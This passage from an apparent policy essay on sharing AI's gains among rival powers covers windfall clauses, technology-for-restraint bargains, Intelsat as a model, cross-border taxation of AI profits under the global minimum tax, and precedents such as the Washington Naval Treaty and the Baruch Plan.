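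The promise is cheap at the time a company makes it. Assuming a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise had an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019, though their stated discount rate of 10% gives a figure closer to $1 billion. A large company could afford either amount. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $447 million in cash.

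The successful company would pay, and independent distributors would spend the money to benefit people around the world, such as those who had lost their jobs to AI. The clause sets no conditions for recipients. To hold an agreement between powers together, it would need one, such as sending money only to countries whose governments had kept to the agreed limits.

A windfall clause might still reduce the temptation to race, because it makes winning less valuable and losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams trade safety for speed. In the earlier example, two equally hostile teams that knew each other's skill faced a 67% risk of disaster. If both pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80% of the money given, the loser gets a benefit worth 0.4 of the prize when its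 rival wins safely, instead of nothing. The risk falls to 45%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36 of the prize.

The clause's effect depends largely on where the money goes. If a team thought the donations were worthless, the clause would leave the risk at 67% and halve the team's expected payoff. A Chinese government asked to support a fund run from Washington might well consider those donations worthless.

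Bova and colleagues deal with free-riding by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so a company risks nothing by signing first. They also find that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

That finding covers the period before anyone has won. In the numerical example, a winner that pays keeps half the prize and values its donations at 0.4, for a total of 0.9, but it would get 1 by refusing to pay. A court could compel an ordinary company to pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A great power could refuse to pay without disrupting any legal proceedings.

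The company's own government could also be an obstacle. Taxes are another possible source of the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest reducing a company's obligations if taxes and donations together became too heavy. The government could exploit this by raising its taxes until little was left for foreigners.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader could instead share technology with a rival in exchange for the rival staying out of the most dangerous research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this bargain between two states. Each can fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. Any discovery by the leading state might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings the winner lasting benefits and the loser lasting harm.

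Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between the two stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both return to racing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

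The bargain works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind, at least when the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is two discoveries behind, both states accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

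The bargain sometimes works only when the stakes are high. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in that example, the bargain fails whatever the gap between the two powers, because the leader would rather race than share. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share even when it is further ahead, and a laggard that far behind still has little hope of winning.

Paying the laggard can fail in cases where sharing technology with it would work. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, which weakens its threat to resume racing. Eventually the leader can stop paying without starting a race. The laggard foresees this and would defect shortly before the payments stopped, so the leader would stop paying sooner. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier payment, and the deal can fail from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard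 remains able to race. However, Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

Nobody has a unit for counting discoveries, so Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A rolling date would be risky, because if AI sped up research, the gap in capability might grow so wide that the leader no longer had any reason to share.

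The bargain can hold even with some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader cannot observe the laggard's research directly, but an accident would reveal it. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is likely to be far off or if accidents would do great harm. A more serious weakness is that the leader has no obligations once it has transformative AI. The laggard agrees to lose in exchange for better conditions until then, which a great power that fears domination would find hard to accept.

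The precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. American and Soviet negotiators initially focused on banning the spread of weapons, and added guarantees of civilian technology after other governments objected. The evidence on whether the exchange worked is mixed. Some studies Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

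The treaty is an even weaker precedent for an agreement among great powers. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their weapons, so it shows what weaker states might accept from stronger ones. China and Russia would be in the position of the weaker states in an AI version led by the United States.

### A jointly owned project

A shared project would give members votes as well as benefits. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Members invested capital and paid to use the system. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies could also win contracts if they offered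 competitive prices and quality.

Each member's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.

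These rules gave America's allies real influence, but would give a rival much less. With its minimum share, the United States could make an important decision with 63% of the votes, overruling members who held the other 37%. If China belonged to a similar AI project, a majority of American allies could later vote to reduce its benefits. China would probably want a veto over any change to its share, even if it let the United States control the engineering.

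The founders agreed within two years, partly because they settled only interim terms. The United States got control while it had the best technology, and the Europeans got a promise of new negotiations, in which they expected to be stronger. The final terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. This fits Fearon's finding that states settle faster when terms will not last long. But the exchange worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. A power that expects to fall further behind has little reason to accept poor terms now in return for new negotiations later.

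Under the interim terms, Intelsat's members had agreed not to set up rival regional networks, though they relaxed this rule in 1973. The United States, the largest contributor, supported the project only as long as it served wider American aims. That support faded as competition cut into Intelsat's business and the end of the Cold War left the United States with less reason to win over developing countries with satellites. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

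The Soviet Union never joined the bargain and launched a small competitor in 1971. Militaries also had their own satellite systems, whereas the same AI model might serve both businesses and armies. Forethought therefore thinks an AI version would be easier with a few close allies, and suggests giving a wider group of members more limited access.

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the Intelsat study, set out his own version in January 2026 in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found the project, give the United States 52% of the votes, and ban the training of frontier models outside it. He thinks most of the gains would come from the project's monopoly and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly owned by democracies would still have to offer China more than it expected to gain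 from building its own AI.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for a looser form of joint ownership, in which investors around the world buy shares in AI companies and receive part of the profits. Governments would not need to create a new organisation first. Investors would risk expropriation, which the proposal tries to reduce. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and a rival power would expect the same treatment of its AI shares in a crisis.

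### Would sharing cost the leader its lead?

The main objection to sharing any technology is that a government that feels safe because it is ahead will not want to help its rival catch up. The rival could take what it received, break the agreement and race from a stronger position. Even purely civilian technology could make the rival richer and free up money for weapons, which matters to a state that cares about relative gains.

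Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares an old discovery with the laggard for each new one it makes. A laggard doing its own research in a race would, on average, advance just as fast, so sharing doesn't narrow the expected gap compared with a race. But American officials who believe that chip controls are widening their lead would compare the bargain with a future in which China falls further behind, and would therefore see a constant gap as a loss.

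A common reply is that the leader can share services without sharing the models behind them. A rival's hospitals, factories and schools could use an American system over the internet while the trained model stayed in American data centres. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote. The leader could refuse forbidden requests and cut off access after a breach, but it could not take back a copied model.

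Providing AI services would still give the rival some capability. Its engineers can train their own models on another model's answers, and a system that helps design ordinary software can also help write the software for training AI. The leader could block the most sensitive uses, but these include some of the most valuable ones, so the rival would value the restricted service less.

More fundamentally, services may fail for the same reason as money. Suppose they are worth 6 a year to the laggard and reduce the leader's payoff by 2 a year. A race would harm the leader by 6 in the first year and by 1 less each year after, as its lead grew. In the sixth year the harm would be only 1, less than the 2 the leader gives up by providing the services, so it would stop. By then the laggard would be too far behind to race. With a discount factor of 0.9, five years of services are worth about 25 to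 the laggard. If racing from the start is worth 4 a year, it is worth 40 in total, so the laggard refuses the offer. It would have accepted permanent services, which are worth 60.

A leader that sold its services at a profit would have its own reason to keep providing them, but the laggard would then be paying for much of its own compensation. Running the system in a neutral country could make it harder for the leader to switch off, but the leader would also lose some control over who could copy it.

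Combining services with older technology looks more promising. The leader could provide current services, which it can withdraw if the laggard races, and hand over older models, which the laggard would keep if it lost the services. The laggard would need enough chips and researchers of its own to make the older models useful. It could use the same chips and researchers to break the agreement, so the leader would have to tolerate some of the danger it wanted to avoid.

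## Taxing AI profits across borders

A country that trails in AI can tax the companies that sell AI to its people and businesses, so it does not have to rely on the leading country's promise to share the gains. How much it can raise depends on how easily those companies can move their profits abroad and how far the leading country's government will go to protect the companies.

### From wages to profits

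Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study what happens to tax systems if machines can do almost all valuable work. Labour now receives about two thirds of output. If its share fell to one third and governments still took 30% of it, their revenue from labour would fall from 20% to 10% of output. To replace the lost revenue, they would need an extra 15% tax on all capital income. Korinek and Lockwood accept that such a fall is not certain, since people may keep paying for some things made by other people.

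The loss is worse for a country that imports its AI. Taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Wossnig 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). Suppose a British company spends £60,000 a year on an employee, of which £20,000 is tax, and replaces that person with an American AI service for £15,000. If the company keeps the £45,000 it saves as profit, Britain can tax it at 25% and collect £11,250. If the AI provider later raises its price to £50,000, the saving shrinks to £10,000 and the British tax on it to £2,500. Most of the income then goes to the provider, which may owe Britain no tax.

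The company may not owe the United States much tax either. A data centre needs land and electricity, but a subsidiary in any country can legally own the trained model. That subsidiary charges the rest of the group a licence fee, which the other subsidiaries deduct from their taxable profits. A subsidiary with sales of 100, other costs of 10 and a licence fee of 85 reports a profit of 5 to the country where its customers live. Tax authorities can challenge the fee, but nobody else sells the same model, so there is no market price to compare it with.

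### Why states undercut one another

George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski gave the standard argument about tax competition in 1986. In their model, many small communities pay for public services by taxing capital, which moves to wherever it earns the most after tax. A community that raises its tax loses capital to its neighbours. Because each community considers its own loss but not its neighbours' gain, they all tax and spend too little.

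Suppose countries A and B each start with 100 units of AI profit, and each percentage point of difference between their tax rates moves 5 units to the country with the lower rate. If both charge 30%, each collects 30. If A cuts its rate to 25%, it attracts 25 units of profit from B and collects 31.25, while B's revenue falls to 22.5. B then maximizes its revenue by charging less than A, and the cuts continue until both charge 20% and collect 20 each. If each point moves 10 units instead, both end up charging 10%.

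Two equal and patient powers could avoid this fairly easily. If both use the grim trigger and the punishment payoff is 20, a discount factor of only 0.11 is enough to keep both tax rates at 30%. If profits are twice as mobile, the threshold rises to 0.33, still below the 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma of racing and restraint. Tax rates are also public, although governments have sometimes granted companies lower rates in confidential rulings.

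Small countries are harder to hold to a common tax rate because they have little domestic profit, and so lose little revenue on it when they cut their rate. At a common rate of 30%, a country with 5 units of domestic profit collects 1.5 in tax. If it cuts its rate to 5% and attracts 50 units of profit from elsewhere, it collects 2.75. It gains 1.25, while the countries that the profit left lose 15 in revenue.

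Some economists welcome tax competition because it restrains wasteful governments. Zodrow and Mieszkowski found that it does no harm if communities have another tax that nobody can escape by moving. Taxes on wages come close to this today, since most workers stay where they are. If AI shrank wages and increased the profits that companies can move abroad, both changes would make tax competition more harmful.

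### How the global minimum tax works

In October 2021, 136 countries and territories, including the United States, China and India, agreed on a plan to stop countries from undercutting each other's corporate tax rates. Its second part, Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million, calculated separately for each country where they operate. If a country charges less, a top-up tax raises the group's rate there to the minimum.

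The rules set the order in which countries may charge the top-up. The low-tax country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can. If that country hasn't adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates can split the top-up under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule.

Take a company that books a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. The top-up is 10.

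| Who has adopted the rules | Low-tax country collects | Parent's country collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the other countries | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| The parent's country as well | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| The low-tax country as well | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Once enough other countries have adopted the rules, the company pays 15 wherever it books the profit, so a low rate no longer attracts it. The low-tax country may as well collect the 10 itself. OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* states that no country has to introduce the tax. None needs to be forced, because a country that stays out leaves money for others to collect. In most of the treaties that Barrett studied, by contrast, the countries that stayed out did best.

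The minimum tax is weaker for data centres than for models. Companies may exclude from the top-up tax an amount of profit equal to a percentage of their payroll and of their buildings and equipment in the country. That percentage is due to settle at 5%. A subsidiary that holds only the rights to a model can exclude almost nothing. One that earns 100 in profit and owns chips and buildings worth 1,000 can exclude 50 of that profit, which cuts the top-up from 10 to 5. Countries can therefore still use low tax rates to compete for data centres.

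Governments can also collect the tax and return some of it to companies. If a government pays a credit in cash, the minimum-tax rules generally count it as income, not as a tax cut. If a country charges a company 15 on a profit of 100 and pays it a credit of 8, then under the rules the company has paid 15 on an income of 108, or 13.9%. The top-up is therefore only 1.2, and the company's net payment is 8.2. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, and asks whether competition for companies will now take other forms, such as incentives.

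The first results are encouraging but limited. Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the OECD estimates the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. More than 60 countries and territories had adopted it by then. The OECD (2026) found that the companies covered paid higher effective tax rates than others, with no statistically significant fall in investment or jobs.

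That finding comes from a comparison of companies just above and just below the €750 million threshold. It may not hold for AI companies with a hundred times as much revenue and far more skilled tax departments. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the OECD had projected gains of 6.5% to 8.1% of corporate tax revenue, partly because it assumed that nearly every country would take part. One early year is a poor test of a long-run forecast, but the shortfall shows how much the tax depends on participation.

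### The American exemption

The United States had backed the 2021 agreement, but Congress never enacted it. President Trump withdrew the country from the project in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. His administration objected above all to the backstop, which could let other countries tax profits American companies earned at home. In May, members of Congress proposed a bill that included section 899, a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". In June, the other G7 governments agreed in principle to exempt American groups from the backstop and the parent-country charge, and lawmakers dropped section 899 from the bill. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that many other governments feared the concession would put their companies at a disadvantage.

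Even so, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to the package of January 2026, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025). It puts the American system "side by side" with the global one. Any country can apply for the same treatment if it has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax at home and a suitable tax on foreign profits, among other conditions. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* reports that only the United States had qualified when the package came out.

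American companies still have to pay domestic top-up taxes abroad. If the company in the example is American and the low-tax country has a domestic top-up, that country collects the 10 as before. If it has none, no other country may collect the 10 under the global rules. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at a rate of 12.6% to 14% according to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens. But this tax applies to all of a company's foreign profits together. If the company also earns 100 in a country that charges 25%, it has paid 30 in tax on 200 of foreign profit, or 15%. It therefore owes the United States nothing more, and its profit in the low-tax country is taxed at only 5%.

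Low-tax countries could now gain by dropping their domestic top-up taxes to attract American companies. But a domestic top-up counts under the global rules only if it treats all groups alike, as Skadden (2026), an American law firm, points out, so a country cannot exempt only the Americans. Suppose American and other groups each book profits of 100 in a country that taxes them at 5% and tops this up to 15%. The country collects 30. Without the top-up it would collect 10, and American profits booked there would have to rise to 500 to bring revenue back to 30. A large centre for multinationals would be unwise to try this, but a country where they book almost no profits might, because it has little revenue to lose.

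The whole system now depends on that calculation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* calls the widespread adoption of domestic top-up taxes a "multilateral bet", and notes that it is in tension with new rules in the same package that allow more tax incentives. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that the exemption will lead some foreign groups to move their headquarters to the United States, or other countries to copy the American system.

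Governments have been writing the exemption into their own laws throughout 2026. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) records that Finland and Japan had enacted parts of the package by the end of March, and that Germany, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg had published draft laws by the end of July. The G7 finance ministers endorsed the package in May. According to RegFollower, a tax news service, the OECD has promised to review by 2029 how many countries have domestic top-up taxes and whether companies have restructured to shift profits. Skadden thinks the United States is very unlikely to lose its status.

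This is the closest thing to a test of how a tax agreement fares when a great power turns against it. The agreement survived, along with the part that any country can enforce on its own territory. But the powers lost the backstop, which would have let them tax another power's companies when its own government chose not to. If American research credits cut a company's tax to 10 on 100 of profit earned in the United States, other countries could have shared a top-up of 5 under the backstop. They can no longer do so, and most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. China and India had endorsed the plan in 2021 but had not enacted the tax by the end of 2025.

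### Taxing sales instead of profits

A country can tax a company's sales to local customers regardless of where the company books its profit. Several countries have done this with digital services taxes, which usually take 2% or 3% of the revenue that large internet companies earn from local users. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and the United Kingdom introduced a 2% tax in 2020.

Taxes on sales are hard to avoid but crude, because they don't depend on profit. If a company has sales of 100 and a profit margin of 30%, a 3% tax on sales takes a tenth of its profit. At a margin of 5%, the tax takes three fifths of its profit, and a company that makes a loss still has to pay. Local customers also bear some of the burden through higher prices.

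The United States treats the taxes as discrimination because most of the companies they apply to are American. In 2020 it announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods, which would have raised about $325 million a year, roughly what France was collecting from its tax. It suspended the tariffs before they took effect. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries with digital taxes and to limit exports of American chips to them.

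For a country that depends on those chips, the second threat is far more serious. If losing access to them would cost it 20 times what its digital tax brings in, it should give up the tax once it thinks there is more than a one-in-twenty chance that Washington will carry out the threat. The United Kingdom has kept its tax so far, and the European Union has a large enough market to retaliate. In January 2023 Business Standard reported an OECD warning that digital taxes and the trade disputes they provoked could reduce world output by up to 1%.

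The other part of the 2021 agreement, Pillar One, was meant to replace these taxes. For multinationals with more than €20 billion in revenue, it would have divided the right to tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of sales among the countries where the customers were. An AI company with sales of 100 and a profit of 40 would have had 7.5 of its profit reallocated. The treaty could not take effect without American ratification, because so many of the companies were American, and the talks stalled. There has since been some renewed activity, but the aim is much more modest than a treaty. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) describes this year's goal as a "shared understanding" of the problem.

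Developing countries have taken the matter to the United Nations, where they have a majority. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to negotiate a framework convention on international tax. Governments are supposed to finish it in 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan voted against, and the American delegation walked out of the first session in February 2025. One of the convention's first two protocols is to cover income from services that companies sell across borders, which would include most AI services. The protocol could let a country withhold tax from each payment to a foreign AI provider.

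However, a convention binds only the states that ratify it, and existing tax treaties with the United States often prevent its partners from taxing such payments. The UN talks could still help a group of countries adopt the same tax together, which would make it harder for the United States to punish them than if one country acted alone.

### Taxes designed for AI

Economists and politicians have proposed many taxes on AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals to tax robots, AI chips and the use of AI models, alongside broader taxes on capital income and wealth. Most supporters of these taxes are concerned with displaced workers in one country. Among rival powers, whether a tax works also depends on where the taxed assets or activity are located, who can collect it without the leading power's consent, and what a power gains by sparing its own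 companies.

| Proposal | Where the tax base sits | Who can collect without the leader | What the leader gains by sparing its own firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on compute | Data centres and chip factories | Countries that host them | More data centres at home |
| Tax on AI use | Customers | Any country with customers | A price advantage at home over foreign AI |
| Tax on excess profits | Wherever companies book them | Low-tax countries, in part | Companies with more money to invest |
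| Public ownership stakes | The companies' shares | Any government allowed to buy | Little, though it can exclude rivals |

The last two columns are inferences from where each tax base is located. Few studies have modelled taxation among rival AI powers. Korinek and Lockwood analyse a single government, as does Wossnig, who treats the rest of the world as one sector that owns assets and receives income.

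Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing chips and data centres while people are still the main consumers, because the tax would discourage useful investment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that companies could move their data centres and model training to countries with lower taxes. Since many of the world's data centres are in the United States, other countries could not collect much.

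Chip factories are a better place to collect the tax because there are so few of them. A tax on TSMC's chips would reach almost every buyer of advanced chips. But Taiwan would have to charge it, and Taiwan depends on American protection. The United States already collects something similar by taking a share of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China, which shows that a power can use a chip tax against a rival as well as to raise money.

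Wossnig describes several American proposals from 2026 to tax AI use through tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge on every token, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on customers' token bills, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

A fixed charge on each token is a poor design. The writer Dave Friedman objects that providers decide how their models divide up text, so they could report fewer tokens for the same work. He also says token prices fall about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a charge of $1 on a million tokens that sell for $10 would go from a 10% tax to a 2,000% tax within a year, as the price fell to 5 cents. Charging a percentage of the bill avoids both problems.

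Friedman also objects that if the United States taxes its own providers, it subsidises foreign ones. With a 10% tax on American companies only, an American model that would sell for 100 costs 110, while a Chinese model still costs 100. Taxing the customer instead avoids this problem. If every American user pays 10% on any AI service, both models cost 110 in the United States, and the American tax doesn't apply to sales elsewhere. Value added tax, which most countries already have, works this way. Korinek and Lockwood favour building AI taxes into it and exempting business customers, whose own products are taxed when consumers buy them.

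A tax on domestic sales of AI services is the easiest AI tax for a weaker power to collect, because the customers are in its own country. It is also less likely than a digital services tax to provoke retaliation, since it treats local and foreign providers alike. But competition between providers determines how much of the tax comes out of the AI company's profits. If there is little competition, consumers may end up paying most of it.

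In the basic version of Wossnig's simulations of a country that imports AI, the technology's foreign owners collect a rent, or profit above what they need to stay in business, worth about an eighth of the country's output. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and compute largely miss this rent because it leaves the country as a licence fee. Only a tax on local sales or on the payment as it crosses the border captures it. A 20% levy on the rent would raise 2.5% of output. If nobody slows the outflow, foreigners eventually own about 70% of the country's capital.

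These results come from a preprint by one researcher, and they depend on how large he assumes the rent to be. He considers an eighth of output a cautious estimate and a quarter quite possible. The rent could be far smaller if open models that anyone can download stay nearly as good as the best ones. The direction of the result is more convincing than the figures because it follows from where the income goes. The model does not include an American government, so it cannot show whether an importing country would be allowed to keep such a levy.

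Korinek and Lockwood consider rents, or excess profits, the best thing to tax, because by definition a company would carry on without them. If a company needs 10 to make an investment worthwhile and earns 40, a government could in principle take nearly all of the other 30 without discouraging the investment. In practice, the 40 may be the reward for a gamble that usually fails, and companies will take fewer such gambles if the government takes the 30 every time.

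A cross-border tax on AI profits has the weakest position of all among rival powers. The model that earns the rent is the easiest asset to move on paper, and only the home government has a strong claim on the profit. Pillar One was meant to share this kind of profit, but it failed because the United States did not consent. The global minimum tax captures some of the rent, but only up to a rate of 15%. The windfall clause is no substitute because it is voluntary.

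**Public stakes.** A government that owns 2% of an AI company receives 2% of its dividends, wherever the company books its profits. Korinek and Lockwood see such stakes, often held through a sovereign wealth fund, as insurance because they pay little if AI stalls and a lot if it replaces most workers, when tax revenue from wages would collapse. Brookings, which published their paper, discloses that Korinek serves unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies in which governments might invest.

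Foreign governments can also get this insurance by buying stakes in AI companies, but it works best for rich middle powers that the leading country trusts. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. A government has to buy its stake at the market price, so it gains only if AI does better than other investors expect, and poor countries can't afford much. A great power would also have trouble buying into its rival's companies. The United States screens foreign investment for security risks and would be very unlikely to let China hold a large share of OpenAI.

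### When a tax slows the race

A power in a race has another reason not to tax its AI companies, because it wants them to grow. Korinek and Lockwood's model of the distant future gives a sense of how much growth a tax could sacrifice. In the model, AI systems own all the capital, and people live on a tax that takes part of it every year. The best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

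The original model does not compare two such economies, but if they were identical except that one collected 4% a year and the other nothing, the first would have a third less capital than the other after ten years. A government that feared domination would hesitate to accept that gap, even if its citizens needed the money. If both collected 4%, their relative strength would stay the same and both populations would benefit.

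This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with taxes in place of training runs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies have the means and the motive to shape such taxes in their own favour. AI companies would certainly tell their governments that a tax helps foreign rivals, which is among the most effective arguments they could use.

A common tax might still be easier to agree on than a limit on AI development, because no country would have to let inspectors into its data centres and a breach wouldn't bring sudden military danger. But a government could charge its AI companies the agreed rate and then return the money through defence contracts with secret terms. The other powers would see the tax rate but not the refund, so a tax agreement between military rivals would also need a way to check subsidies.

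## Past agreements and role-playing exercises

The closest precedent for an agreement among great powers to limit AI is probably the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Five powers agreed to cap their battleships, which they all thought would decide the next war at sea.

### Five navies and the battleship

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets. American plans alone would have produced about 50 modern battleships. None of them could easily afford an arms race, and in November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building for ten years and scrap much of what they had. Under the resulting treaty, the United States gave up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

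| Power | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Battleship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Historians often give the last two ratios as 1.75, but the tonnages work out at 1.67.

Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. It expected to fight the American fleet in two halves, one from each ocean. If the American fleet had a strength of 10, Japan would face 5 in the first battle, and the navy thought a strength of 7 was enough for that but 6 was not. The head of the delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because Japan would have lost a building race. He also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval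 Conference of 1921-22* explains. In return for Japan's acceptance, the three largest navies agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which left Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific.

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept and could hold out for it. The deal may have been a poor one in the long run, because the ratio became a lasting grievance among Japanese officers.

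The main articles of the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), provided for no inspections, but the powers could see each other's battleships under construction. To limit the spread of warships to outsiders, the articles barred members from building oversized warships for non-members or transferring any warship to a foreign navy. Each member also had to tell the others when it started building a warship for a non-member.

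The treaty largely stopped the race in battleships. Apart from two British ships that it expressly allowed, no member started a new one until France did in 1932. The navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number, and every navy built up to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to fix this, but in 1930 the three largest navies capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A cap on the computing power used to train AI could likewise push developers towards methods that the cap doesn't cover.

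Some members cheated. Italy built cruisers well over the limit and lied about their weight, and in 1935 France began more battleship tonnage than it was allowed. These violations did not end the treaty, probably because a slightly heavier cruiser gave nobody a decisive advantage.

Japan ended the treaty legally. Any member could withdraw with two years' notice, which Japan gave on 29 December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had all refused. He added that Japan did not intend to expand its navy. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan started building the *Yamato*,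 which was nearly twice the old maximum size.

Wright (2021) links Japan's withdrawal from the treaty to the military's growing influence over the government. If that is right, better inspections would not have saved the treaty, because the officers who took Japan out of it valued naval expansion more, and American goodwill less, than the government that had signed it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoffs stay fixed, but a change of government can alter a real country's payoffs within a few years.

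### Who gives up the lead first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishing violators.

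Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then agree on controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

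Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 3 to each government, no agreement is worth 2, and going first is worth 0 if the other then backs out. Going first makes sense only if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to follow. If both put that chance at one half, neither goes first, although both would prefer the completed agreement.

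Smaller steps would help. If a failed first step left a government with a payoff of 1.8 instead of 0, a one-in-six chance that the other government would follow through would be enough. But the United States couldn't have given up its knowledge, even in steps. Its scientists would still have known how to make a bomb after the last one was gone, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned. A leading AI power that deleted its best model would keep a similar advantage.

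It is also possible that neither government wanted the completed agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and President Truman told Baruch not to give up the American bombs until the United States was sure that nobody else could arm against it. The US Navy tested two bombs in the Pacific while the commission was meeting. If both leaders preferred to have the bomb whatever the other did, no sequence of steps would have worked.

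### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but little proof until 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to the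 programme in 1992.

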